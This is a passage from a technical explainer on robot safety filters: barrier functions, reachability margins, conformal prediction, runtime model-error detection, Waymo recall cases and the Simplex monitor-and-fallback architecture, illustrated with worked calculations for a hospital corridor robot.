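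Some systems can be split into smaller ones that a computer solves separately. Bansal and colleagues describe cases where the combined answer is exact, and others where designers treat some state variables as disturbances, which makes the answer more cautious but still safe. Designers can also train a neural network to approximate V. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) applies a learned filter to a four-legged robot that has to jump a gap and has 36 state variables, too many for a grid. In simulation, a second trained network chose pushes of up to 30 N anywhere on the robot's body. Over 1,000 episodes per filter, the paper's filter succeeded significantly more often than two alternatives, and the real robot also made the jump. But these were only the worst pushes the second network had found, whereas a grid computation considers all possible pushes within the limit, up to the accuracy of the grid.

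### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier function gives a condition that the robot can check at the present moment, without looking ahead. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The robot may then use any command that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts inside the set stays there. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if some available command satisfies the condition at every state in the set.

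A safety filter can enforce this condition on any other controller by choosing the allowed command closest to the one that controller proposes. For many robots this is a small optimisation problem that an onboard computer can solve hundreds of times a second.

The condition relies on the model to predict how h will change. Suppose the true motion is dx/dt = F(x, u) + w, where F is the model and w is a model error no larger than p. The ordinary condition checks only the model:

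∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ∇h is the gradient, the direction in which h rises fastest. The worst error pushes the robot in exactly the opposite direction and lowers the rate of change of h by ‖∇h‖p. The robust condition therefore subtracts that amount in advance:

∇h(x) · F(x, u) − ‖∇h(x)‖p ≥ −α(h(x)).

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) is an early analysis of barrier functions under model errors. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens when the designer gets p wrong.

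To illustrate their result, suppose the corridor robot has to stay at least 20 cm from a wall and its software can set its sideways speed directly. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 20 cm, and let α(h) = 0.5h, in metres per second. At 60 cm from the wall, the ordinary condition lets the robot approach at up to 20 cm/s. If the floor may push it towards the wall at up to 5 cm/s, the robust condition allows only 15 cm/s. At the 20 cm line, the robot has to steer away at 5 cm/s to cancel the push.

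Now suppose that the floor really does push at 5 cm/s, and that a faulty planner keeps steering at the wall. The robot's closest approach depends on the push that the designer assumed:

| Assumed push | Closest approach to the wall |
|---|---|
| none | 10 cm |
| 2.5 cm/s | 15 cm |
| 5 cm/s (correct) | 20 cm |
| 10 cm/s | 30 cm |

Underestimating the bound lets the robot cross the safety boundary by an amount proportional to the error, and overestimating it keeps the robot unnecessarily far away. Alan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated an upright pendulum with a 2 kg weight and a sideways force of up to 2 N. The pendulum stayed in its safe set with the correct bound, left the set when they halved the bound, and stayed in a smaller part of the set when they doubled it.

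The filter is quick to run, but finding a valid h can be hard. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an open problem for nonlinear systems with limited motors. It also warns that a robust margin can leave the filter with no allowed command. For example, if the floor could push the robot at 30 cm/s and the robot could move sideways at only 20 cm/s, the robot could not hold the 20 cm line. The filter also needs the robot's true state, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) develops a version for noisy estimates.

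### A simple planner and enlarged obstacles

A robot that replans several times a second often plans with a very simple model, such as a point that can change direction instantly, because planning with a detailed one takes too long. The real robot cannot follow such a plan exactly. Engineers commonly enlarge the obstacles by a rule-of-thumb margin, which makes collisions less likely but does not guarantee safety. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, introduced a way to calculate a margin that does. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also titled *FaSTrack*, generalised the method and proved its guarantees.

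The calculation is another pursuit game. The real robot chases the planned point, while the point and the disturbance both act to widen the gap. The value function gives the largest gap that can open up, and its smallest value is the tracking error bound. The computer solves the game before the robot sets off, using only the robot's position relative to the point, so it needs neither a map nor a route. The solution also provides a tracking controller that keeps the robot within the bound.

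In operation, the robot repeats these steps:

1. Detect obstacles and enlarge them by the tracking error bound.
2. Plan a path for the point around the enlarged obstacles, using any planner.
3. Follow the point with any controller while the error is well inside the bound, and with the precomputed tracking controller when the error approaches it.

If the point never enters an enlarged obstacle, the robot never hits the real one.

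For motion along a line, the game is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the planner moves its point at up to v and can reverse it instantly, while the corridor robot can change speed at only 1.2 m/s². When the point reverses, the robot first has to stop and then speed up in the other direction. Meanwhile, its position relative to the point shifts by 2v²/1.2. If the robot normally trails the point by half this distance, it ends up the same distance away on the other side. The tracking error bound is therefore

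v² / 1.2,

or 21 cm at 0.5 m/s and 83 cm at 1 m/s, ignoring the reaction time.

If the same bound applied sideways, a robot 50 cm wide would need a gap of 92 cm at 0.5 m/s, so it could pass a hospital bed that leaves 1 m free. At 1 m/s it would need a gap of about 2.2 m, which is wider than the corridor. The planner would find no route, even though a careful driver could get through.

The proof depends on how fast the point moves, how the robot moves and how large the disturbance can be, but not on how the planner chooses a path. The hospital can therefore install a new planner, even a learned one that nobody has verified, without recalculating the bound, as long as it keeps to the same point model and avoids the enlarged obstacles. Software can check both conditions. If the robot gets weaker brakes, engineers recalculate the bound but don't need to change the planner. If the obstacles are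 stationary and the point can stop instantly, the sensors need a range of at least the bound plus the distance the point moves in one planning step.

Chen and colleagues simulated a car with five state variables that followed a simpler car model with three. The calculation used about 55 million grid points and took roughly 23 hours and 2 GB of memory. They described five variables as the most the grid method can handle. Once the car was driving, planning took about 66 milliseconds per step, and looking up the tracking command took about 2 milliseconds. The bound on the tracking error was 0.065 in the simulation's units of length, and the error stayed below 0.05 when the tracking controller was in use. The bound was larger than the observed error because it allows for a planner that makes the error as large as possible, which no real planner does.

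They also simulated a quadrotor with ten state variables that followed a point moving at up to 0.5 m/s in each direction. The equations split into two systems of four variables and one of two. The four-variable calculations took about 12 hours, and the two-variable one took 15 seconds. With wind of up to 0.1 m/s, the bound was about 0.9 m, and the quadrotor stayed within it even in the worst-case simulated wind. But enlarging obstacles by 0.9 m closes any gap narrower than 1.8 m, so a quadrotor with this guarantee could not fly through an ordinary doorway.

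### Robust filters on robots with wrong models

An ordinary barrier function can fail when its model is wrong. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) describes a simulation in which a quadrotor had to fly around an obstacle using an inaccurate model. With a standard barrier filter, the quadrotor hit the obstacle. Filters that adapted to the error kept it safe, but its path oscillated more. The paper's own robust filter, which changes the target path before the quadrotor starts to follow it, kept the flight safe and made it smoother.

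Tests on real robots tend to combine a model with an extra margin. *ORN-CBF* (2025) tested each method in ten runs with a wheeled robot among randomly placed obstacles. Both of its learned barrier filters succeeded in all ten runs, while the other three methods succeeded in 2, 4 and 7. The barrier value occasionally fell slightly below zero because of model errors and sensor noise, but a small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

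*Layered Safety* (2026) tested filters on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and traced some failures to a model like the one in the wall example above. One filter assumed that the software could set the robot's velocity at will, ignoring the robot's limits, and it considered only the present moment. A second filter planned ahead but failed because it ran too slowly for moving obstacles. Using both filters together gave the highest success rate in every experiment, including one in which a humanoid robot had to avoid a yoga ball rolling at 1.1 m/s.

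A loss of grip seems to be especially hard to handle. *SafeMind* (2026) tested a four-legged robot with 50 N pushes, 10 cm drops, 300 ms without perception and a sudden fall in the friction coefficient to below 0.1. Its filter, which allows for uncertainty, had no failures in 200 episodes of each test, while the alternatives failed in 3% to 8%. Brief safety violations were most common after the loss of friction, at 2.38%, compared with 1.07% to 1.44% in the other tests. The paper concludes that severe errors in the model of ground contact are still a dominant source of risk. With friction that low, the corridor robot could brake at no more than about 1 m/s², so its 1.2 m/s² guarantee would no longer apply.

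### Where does the bound come from?

The proof assumes a disturbance bound, but someone has to choose it. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) say in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that known bounds are uncommon in practice and lead to overly conservative behaviour.

One way to set the bound is to measure the braking. Suppose the corridor robot makes 99 test stops and uses the weakest braking it recorded as its bound. If the next stop happens under the same conditions, the chance that its braking is weaker than the bound is at most 1 in 100. The guarantee is then probabilistic, and it depends on the tests matching the conditions in which the robot operates, so tests on a dry floor don't support a guarantee on a wet one.

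Small probabilities of failure also add up over a long trip. Mestres and colleagues show that if each step satisfies the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. For a one-minute trip of 600 steps and a 99% chance of staying safe, δ can be at most about 1 in 60,000. If the designer knows only the mean and variance of the change in the barrier value, their formula requires a margin of about 244 standard deviations. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a little over 4 would be enough. Not knowing the shape of the distribution can therefore require a much larger margin than not knowing a single parameter. Mestres and colleagues also note that if the noise is unbounded, every controller will eventually let the robot leave the safe set, so safety can be guaranteed only for a limited time.

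A robot can also narrow the bound while it runs. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) points out that uncertainty about a fixed parameter shrinks as data comes in, whereas a worst-case design continues to guard against the whole original range. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a small quadrotor whose filter compares 250,000 candidate values of the outside force with its most recent measurements. The quadrotor stayed clear of an obstacle while carrying a swinging payload that kept changing the force. The designers still had to choose a limit, however, and in that test the candidates covered only forces of up to 0.1 N in each horizontal direction.

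The same is true when the world model is learned. In Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* (2026), a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as its model expected. Filters trained on this inaccurate model intervened too late, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter enlarged its set of possible errors when its predictions began to fail, and steered the car away in time. But they say the method gives no formal safety guarantee, because it can respond only to errors that have already appeared.

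In *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a condition that does not require the designer to know the bound on the disturbance, though their proof assumes that one exists. They tested the method in two simulations. On a real robot, the motors must also be strong enough to resist the disturbance, and an engineer still needs an estimate of its size to check this.

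Sometimes the designer knows the size of the disturbance but has described it in an unhelpful way. Suppose a passing trolley knocks the corridor robot from behind and adds 0.5 m/s to its speed within 0.1 s. That is an acceleration of 5 m/s². A bound of 5 m/s² at every instant would allow the push to continue for ever, and brakes of 2 m/s² could never overcome it. No state would count as safe. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, instead limit the total disturbance over time. They calculate the smallest total that could cause a failure while a fixed fallback controller is in charge. If this is at least D, any disturbance with a smaller total is harmless. The filter switches to the fallback when the figure drops to D. For the trolley, the limit would be a total speed change of 0.5 m/s, and the worst case is a knock just as an obstacle appears. On a clean floor the robot then needs

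0.3 × 2.5 + 2.5² / (2 × 2) = 2.31 m

to stop, so the knock calls for a longer clear distance but no longer rules out every state.

In a simulation by So and colleagues, two robust Hamilton-Jacobi filters let the robot collide when short disturbances exceeded the limits the filters assumed. The new filter kept the robot safe in the runs they show. Larger limits made the Hamilton-Jacobi filters safer but also made them intervene more. The proof covers the exact calculation, but So and colleagues approximate it with a neural network, which they check only by testing. The proof also does not cover a steady push that never ends, such as one from a sloping floor, because its total eventually exceeds any limit.

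The operator can also change the conditions so that the bound holds. The hospital might keep the robot out of the corridor while the floor is wet, or measure the grip of each floor separately. Jäger and colleagues divide the range of possible parameters into smaller parts, calculate a safe region for each and choose between them during operation. If the corridor robot knew that a particular floor allowed braking at 1.6 m/s² or more, it could travel at 1.83 m/s instead of 1.63 m/s with 1.6 m of clear view. This works only if the robot can tell which floor it is on.

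A larger margin requires less knowledge, but the cost rises steadily. With the robot seeing 1.6 m ahead, the speed it can use depends on the weakest braking that the designer wants to cover:

| Weakest braking | Stopping distance from 2 m/s | Highest safe speed | Time for 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1.6 m | 2 m/s | 15 s |
| 1.2 m/s² | 2.27 m | 1.63 m/s | 18 s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.6 m | 1.12 m/s | 27 s |
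| 0.1 m/s² | 20.6 m | 0.54 m/s | 56 s |

Designing for 0.5 m/s² would cover the cooking oil mentioned earlier, but the robot would take almost twice as long to deliver the medicines. If the brakes might not work at all, no positive speed is safe. These methods don't determine which events are unlikely enough to ignore when setting the robot's speed, so the hospital has to decide.

No margin can cover the open stairwell either, because the robot's occupancy grid cannot represent it. The hospital can put a gate across the stairs, but only if someone has noticed the danger. The scanner can detect the gate and the grid can represent it, so the existing proof covers it like any other obstacle.

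## Can a robot notice in time that its model is wrong?

A robot can check its disturbance bound while it drives. Its model predicts what the sensors will read a moment later, and the difference between that prediction and the actual reading, called the prediction error, is a noisy measurement of the model error. A large prediction error suggests that the model is wrong, but the warning helps only if the robot can still avoid a failure.

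Suppose the corridor robot rolls onto a ramp that is missing from its map and is suddenly moving at 3 m/s instead of 2 m/s. In a tenth of a second it travels 30 cm, when its model predicted 20 cm. To avoid false alarms from sensor noise, its software waits for two such readings in a row, and the robot covers 60 cm in that time. If the brakes still deliver 2 m/s², it then needs

0.3 × 3 + 3² / (2 × 2) = 3.15 m

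to stop, or 3.75 m from the start of the ramp. If the ramp begins 4 m before a wall, the robot stops 25 cm short. If the ramp begins 3.5 m before the wall, the alarm is just as prompt, but the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s. With no alarm it would have started its stop 1.6 m from the wall and hit it at about 2.5 m/s.

Some errors give no early sign. Dust on the floor weakens a robot's braking but hardly affects its motion at a steady speed, so its predictions stay accurate until it brakes. If it starts an emergency stop 1.7 m from an obstacle, the first prediction error appears 1.1 m from the obstacle, when the robot is already braking as hard as it can. A robot that tests its brakes at the entrance to the corridor detects the same error while it still has room to slow down.

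Jaime Fisac told Princeton Engineering that the gap between model and world is "going to show up at the least convenient time". He wants robots to respond when their predictions are failing, early enough to avoid situations with no way out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a hypothetical example of such a situation. A robot's internal state loses the location of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and the delay before the robot can act leaves too little time to stop.

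### Checking a disturbance bound in flight

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method for catching such errors. The robot learns a bound on disturbances from flight data and keeps checking that bound. Fisac and colleagues believed this was the first reachability method to check during operation whether its guarantee still holds.

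Their test vehicles were quadrotors learning to fly up and down without hitting the floor or ceiling. The disturbance is whatever acceleration the model fails to predict, and it may differ with height and speed. Each measurement of it is the observed acceleration minus the predicted one. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a whole function from scattered measurements, turns these into an estimate and a standard deviation σ for every combination of height and speed. The bound at each state is

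estimate ± 1.96σ,

which contains the disturbance at that state with 95% probability. From this bound, a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation gives the value function V and a fallback controller.

That calculation can take seconds or minutes, during which the quadrotor keeps flying and collecting measurements. The software therefore also uses all the measurements so far to calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state is still inside the bound. The learning controller may fly the quadrotor only while V is positive and this probability is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

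Suppose the bound on the floor's sideways push in the corridor runs from −2 to 2 cm/s. New readings move the estimated push from zero to 1.5 cm/s without changing the standard deviation. The probability that the push is inside the bound drops from 95% to 69%. With a threshold of 80%, the fallback takes over, even though the estimate is still inside the bound. A higher threshold would trigger the fallback after smaller deviations, and a lower one would raise the risk that the push leaves the bound before the fallback acts.

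In one flight, the quadrotor started with a cautious bound of ±1.5 m/s² on the disturbance. After 10 seconds it replaced this bound with one that was too narrow, because it had collected too little data. The measured disturbance kept coming close to the edge of the new bound, so the fallback repeatedly took over and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data the software had a better bound, and the quadrotor could fly low again.

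In another experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan on the ground, pointed at the quadrotor. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, although its controller allowed for disturbances of ±2 m/s². With the check, the fallback took over as the quadrotor descended into the airflow, and it avoided that region for the rest of the flight. They compared one flight with the check and one without, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

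The fan's effect increased towards the ground, so the quadrotor met a weak version of it first. The theory also relies on gradual change. Suppose the disturbance is a distance m inside the edge of a constant bound, changes by at most L per metre, and the robot moves at speed v. Then it stays inside the bound for at least

m / (L × v).

If the push on the corridor robot is 3 cm/s inside its bound and changes by at most 1 cm/s per metre of floor, a robot moving at 2 m/s has at least 1.5 s before the push exceeds that bound, which is enough for its 1.3 s emergency stop. If the push can change by 5 cm/s per metre, the robot may have only 0.3 s. At the edge of an oil spill, grip changes almost instantly, so the robot may get no warning.

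This check's guarantee is also local. When the fallback takes over, V does not decrease at that moment, with at least the calculated probability. Guaranteeing safety for all time would require the bound to hold at every state on a surface around the failure set. Numerical methods could calculate that joint probability for only about 25 states, so Fisac and colleagues used the local check in their flights and described it as a best effort.

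### Predictions that widen when people act unexpectedly

A person in the corridor can change direction at any moment. A robot that allowed for every path the person might take would rarely find a way past, so it needs to predict where the person will go. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) let a robot rely on its prediction only as long as the person's behaviour matches it.

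The robot assumes that a person at position x usually chooses actions that serve her goal, and gives each action u the probability

P(u | x; β) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′)),

where the sum covers every action u′ that she could take. Q measures how well an action serves the goal. In their tests it is minus the total distance she would walk to her destination if she started with that action. The number β, which cognitive scientists call the rationality coefficient, determines how strongly the robot expects her to take the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at very large β she always takes the shortest route.

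The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β. After each observed action it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′),

where this sum covers all the values β′. Any β that made the observed action likely gains probability.

Suppose a nurse is walking towards a door at the far end of the corridor. At each step she can go straight on or veer left or right, and veering adds 0.3 m to her route. The robot considers only two values, β = 10 and β = 0.05, and starts with 50% on each. With β = 10 it gives a step straight ahead a probability of 91%, and with β = 0.05 only 34%. The nurse takes three steps straight ahead and then starts veering left to avoid the wet patch, which the robot doesn't know about:

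| Observed so far | Probability of β = 10 | Predicted chance that her next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| three steps straight | 95% | 6% |
| then one step left | 73% | 12% |
| then a second step left | 27% | 25% |
| then a third step left | 5% | 32% |

The predicted chance of another step left rises from 6% to 25% after two steps, so the robot gives her more room on that side. The same happens on her right, because a low β spreads the prediction in every direction.

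A long record of predictable behaviour can delay the robot in noticing that its model is wrong. If she had first taken ten steps straight ahead, she would have to take five steps to the left before the probability of β = 10 fell below a half. Fisac and colleagues therefore mix the probabilities slightly between updates, which gives older observations less weight.

The nurse is behaving rationally, and her behaviour looks odd only because the robot's model omits the wet patch. For this reason, Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model. The method can therefore respond to a missing possibility without identifying it. But a low β only spreads probability over actions already in the model. Their model has a person either standing still or walking at about 1 m/s, with the speed adjusted to a running average of her recent motion. If a child breaks into a run, even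 the widest prediction is too narrow until that average reflects the new speed.

To plan a path, the robot calculates where the person might be at each future moment and rejects any point with more than a 1% chance of collision. The collision check includes a margin for tracking error, calculated with FaSTrack. Fisac and colleagues estimate the risk of a whole path as the risk at its worst moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, since the true risk is at least that high, and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

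The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. When the robot knew the person's destination and nothing was in the way, updating its confidence, β, made little difference. When people had to walk round a coffee spill missing from the robot's model, the quadcopter that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. With β fixed at 10 or 0.05, it came closer to people and took longer to reach its goal. When people walked to a destination the robot did not know about, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

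*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) extends the idea by having the designer set the lowest value of β according to how much unexpected behaviour the robot should guard against. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) also extends it by estimating β and the person's goal together, since both may change during a walk, and uses hardware acceleration for the calculation.

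### An error margin from past errors

Both methods depend on an assumed form for the uncertainty, a Gaussian process for the wind and an exponential formula for people. Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a margin without assuming any such form.

Suppose the corridor robot predicts where each person it meets will be one second later, and its operator has recorded the errors from 99 encounters. The operator wants a margin that the error will exceed at most 5% of the time, so they sort the errors and use the 95th smallest, say 40 cm. If the next encounter is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. The 99 test stops in the previous section worked the same way, except that the bound was the most extreme result, which lowered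 the chance to 1%.

With n past errors and a target miss rate m, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − m), rounded up.

A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 past errors, because with fewer, k is larger than n. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. The rate is an average over all encounters, so if 4% of them are with running children, the margin could be too small in every one of those encounters and still meet the 5% target.

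The ranking argument works only if the errors are exchangeable, which means that every order of the same errors is equally likely. This holds for errors from separate encounters under the same conditions, but it may not hold when weekday errors are followed by an error on a crowded Sunday.

A robot can break exchangeability through its own behaviour. Suppose the operator recorded the 99 errors while the robot drove without a margin. With the 40 cm margin, the robot swerves wider around people. Some of them step aside in response, occasionally to the same side as the robot, and the old data contains no such encounters. The operator could collect new errors and find that the margin should be 60 cm. But with a 60 cm margin the robot swerves wider still, and people may respond differently again.

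Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for conditions that change. It adjusts the margin after every prediction, using a setting a(t) that starts at the target miss rate m:

a(t+1) = a(t) + s × (m − miss(t)).

Here miss(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and s is the step size. The next margin covers a share 1 − a(t+1) of the past errors. With a target miss rate of 20% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the setting a by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises a by 0.01. Four successes cancel one miss, so in the long run about one prediction in five is a miss, even if the errors are not exchangeable.

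After T predictions, the miss rate differs from 20% by at most

(0.8 + 0.05) / (0.05 × T) = 17 / T.

That is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 predictions but 17 points after 100. If conditions change after a long quiet period has raised the setting to its maximum, up to 26 predictions in a row can miss before the setting drops to zero. At 15 predictions per second, this takes 1.7 s, longer than the corridor robot's emergency stop. At zero, the method makes the margin infinite, so the robot would have to assume that a person could be anywhere.

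### When a learned model is confidently wrong

Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference in a safety filter for learned world models. At each step the filter works as follows:

1. Measure: convert the new camera image into a latent and compare it with the latent that the model predicted. The distance between them is the prediction error.
2. Set a radius: apply adaptive conformal inference to the errors so far, up to a fixed cap.
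3. Search: within this radius of the next predicted latent, find the one with the lowest safety value. This value is a learned version of V.
4. Act: if the lowest value is at or below a threshold, replace the proposed action with one from a learned fallback policy.

The radius starts at the cap, so the robot is most cautious before it has collected any errors. Without a cap, the search could reach latents that don't correspond to anything physical. Cao and Bansal set the cap with ordinary conformal prediction, using errors from recorded runs.

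They compared their filter with three others. LatentSafe uses the learned safety value as it is and does not adapt during operation. UNISafe runs an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the same quantity, and treats a state as unsafe when they disagree strongly. ACoFi adjusts its safety threshold by comparing the current safety value with the value calculated one step later.

In the slippery-car test from the previous section, the world model had learned from 1,500 drives without the slippery zone. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, which gave Cao and Bansal's filter its early warning. The car crashed with each of the other three filters. ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The two values ACoFi compares come from the same wrong model, so they can be consistent even when both are wrong.

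UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its alarm level until the crash. Cao and Bansal then mapped the score over many positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the track. They describe the ensemble as confidently wrong, probably because all its networks had learned from the same drives at normal speed. On the corridor robot's ramp, for example, three networks might predict that the robot will travel 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 cm in the next tenth of a second. These predictions differ by at most 2 mm, but all are about 10 cm short of the 30 cm the robot actually travels.

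In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which failed. Even without deliberate changes, the model was inaccurate enough that LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others.

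Cao and Bansal then disrupted the model by changing the length of its time steps or feeding it old images. Their filter still succeeded most often and failed far less than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled before finishing because UNISafe's networks disagreed so often in this more complex task that the fallback kept taking over. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished than before, partly because the main controller had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

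The hardware experiment used a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded commands, half from successful throws and half from failed ones, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. There were three conditions with 20 successful and 20 failed replays each, which makes 480 runs for the four filters:

- In ordinary replays, all four filters prevented many failures.
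- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, because the motion was unlike the training data and also caused large prediction errors.
- When the images were ten frames old, or about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

These results are good evidence that measured error can reveal problems that ensemble disagreement misses. But each condition has only 20 replays of each kind, and the replayed commands could not respond to what the filter did. Replay also removed the situation in which UNISafe had made the simulated arm stall. The new filter took about 40 ms per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but that still fits within the arm's 67 ms control cycle.

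Cao and Bansal claim no formal safety guarantee, but they prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their hardware settings, there is a 75% probability that this happens in at most 45% of time steps in the long run. The limit applies only if new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which they may not be if the recordings lack the fallback's recovery actions. Even when the error stays within the radius, there is no proof that the robot will recover, because the safety value and the fallback policy were both trained in the same inaccurate world model. The filter also cannot detect errors in anything the latent leaves out.

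### Robotaxis that drove on

In December 2023 a driverless Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle. The taxi was doing 23 mph, according to a crash report submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The tow truck kept going, and Waymo (2024) says that a few minutes later another of its taxis hit the same pickup in the same way. Neither taxi had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

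The pickup was facing backwards, and its front wheels, now at the rear, were turned to one side, so it did not follow directly behind the tow truck. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, Waymo's software could wrongly predict a towed vehicle's motion when it was persistently angled like this. Because the angle persisted, the software probably made a similar error at each update. A monitor comparing each predicted position with the next measured one could have caught this if the taxi had tracked the pickup for long enough. From 23 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 7.5 m and 1.5 s, plus any reaction time. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles, and NHTSA lists all as repaired by 12 January 2024.

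A vehicle can detect a problem and still respond wrongly. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* covers a 2026 recall of 3,791 Waymo taxis. On faster roads, these taxis could detect standing water and slow down but fail to stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty one reached an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports that it drove in at reduced speed. Slowing down makes sense on a slippery surface, but a car has to stop before water it cannot get through.

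In a crash on 8 May 2026, a Waymo taxi's sensors may have given no warning. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* says the taxi stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of him. The junction looked clear, so the taxi rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Until that vehicle appeared, the sensors showed the clear junction that the taxi's model predicted. To stay stopped, the taxi had to remember the officer's signal after losing sight of him.

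## How can a robot safely use a component that nobody has verified?

In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller drives the robot while a verified fallback is ready to take over. Engineers need to verify only the fallback and the switching rule, and can know very little about the unverified controller.

Later work usually traces the design to Lui Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) says the design was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical machines. Engineers also used it to update a controller's software while the machine was running. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) lists avionics among its uses and cites a 2000 study on landing an F-16 fighter automatically. Today the unverified controller is often a neural network.

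A Simplex design has three parts:

- The unverified controller drives in normal conditions. It can be a learned planner, another company's software or any other program that performs well.
- The fallback controller is usually slower or more cautious, but it can keep the robot safe from any state in its recoverable set.
- The monitor checks the robot's state at fixed intervals and decides which of the two controllers drives. It also has to be verified.

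### When must the monitor step in?

If the monitor waits until the robot has left the recoverable set, the fallback can no longer save it. The monitor therefore has to look ahead to its next check:

the unverified controller keeps control only if every state that the robot could reach before the next check lies in the recoverable set.

This covers every command the controller could send, so nobody has to predict which one it will choose.

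Suppose the hospital installs a learned planner on the corridor robot. The robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, the monitor checks it every 0.1 s, and the planner can accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The fallback brakes in a straight line, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and a worst-case deceleration of 1.2 m/s². If the planner accelerates as hard as it can until the next check, the robot covers

1.5 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.155 m

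and reaches 1.6 m/s. From that speed it needs

0.3 × 1.6 + 1.6² / (2 × 1.2) = 1.55 m

to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene when less than about 1.70 m is clear.

At a steady 1.5 m/s the robot needs only 1.39 m to stop. If the planner was not about to accelerate, the robot stops 31 cm earlier than it had to, because the monitor cannot know what the planner will do. Less frequent checks make this loss larger:

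| Time between checks | Clear distance at which the monitor steps in |
|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1.45 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.70 m |
| 0.5 s | 3.14 m |

A monitor that checked only the present state would let the planner continue with 1.40 m of clear space ahead. If the planner then accelerated the robot for 0.1 s, the fallback would take over at 1.6 m/s with 1.245 m left, and the robot would hit the obstacle at about 0.85 m/s.

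Nesti and colleagues left out the look-ahead on one of their test machines, a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The monitor had to run every 2 ms, which left little time to compute the look-ahead. Their estimate of the recoverable set was also much smaller than the real one, so a state just outside the estimate was probably still recoverable. No failure of this kind occurred in their experiments, but they acknowledge that a guarantee requires the look-ahead.

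The calculation also depends on the acceleration limit of 1 m/s². If the robot's motors can deliver 3 m/s², the planner could bring the robot to 1.8 m/s by the next check. The monitor would then have to step in at 2.06 m, so a threshold of 1.70 m would be too short. The limit should therefore come from the motors or from verified code that caps the planner's commands, not from a description of how the planner normally behaves.

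### When can the unverified controller have control back?

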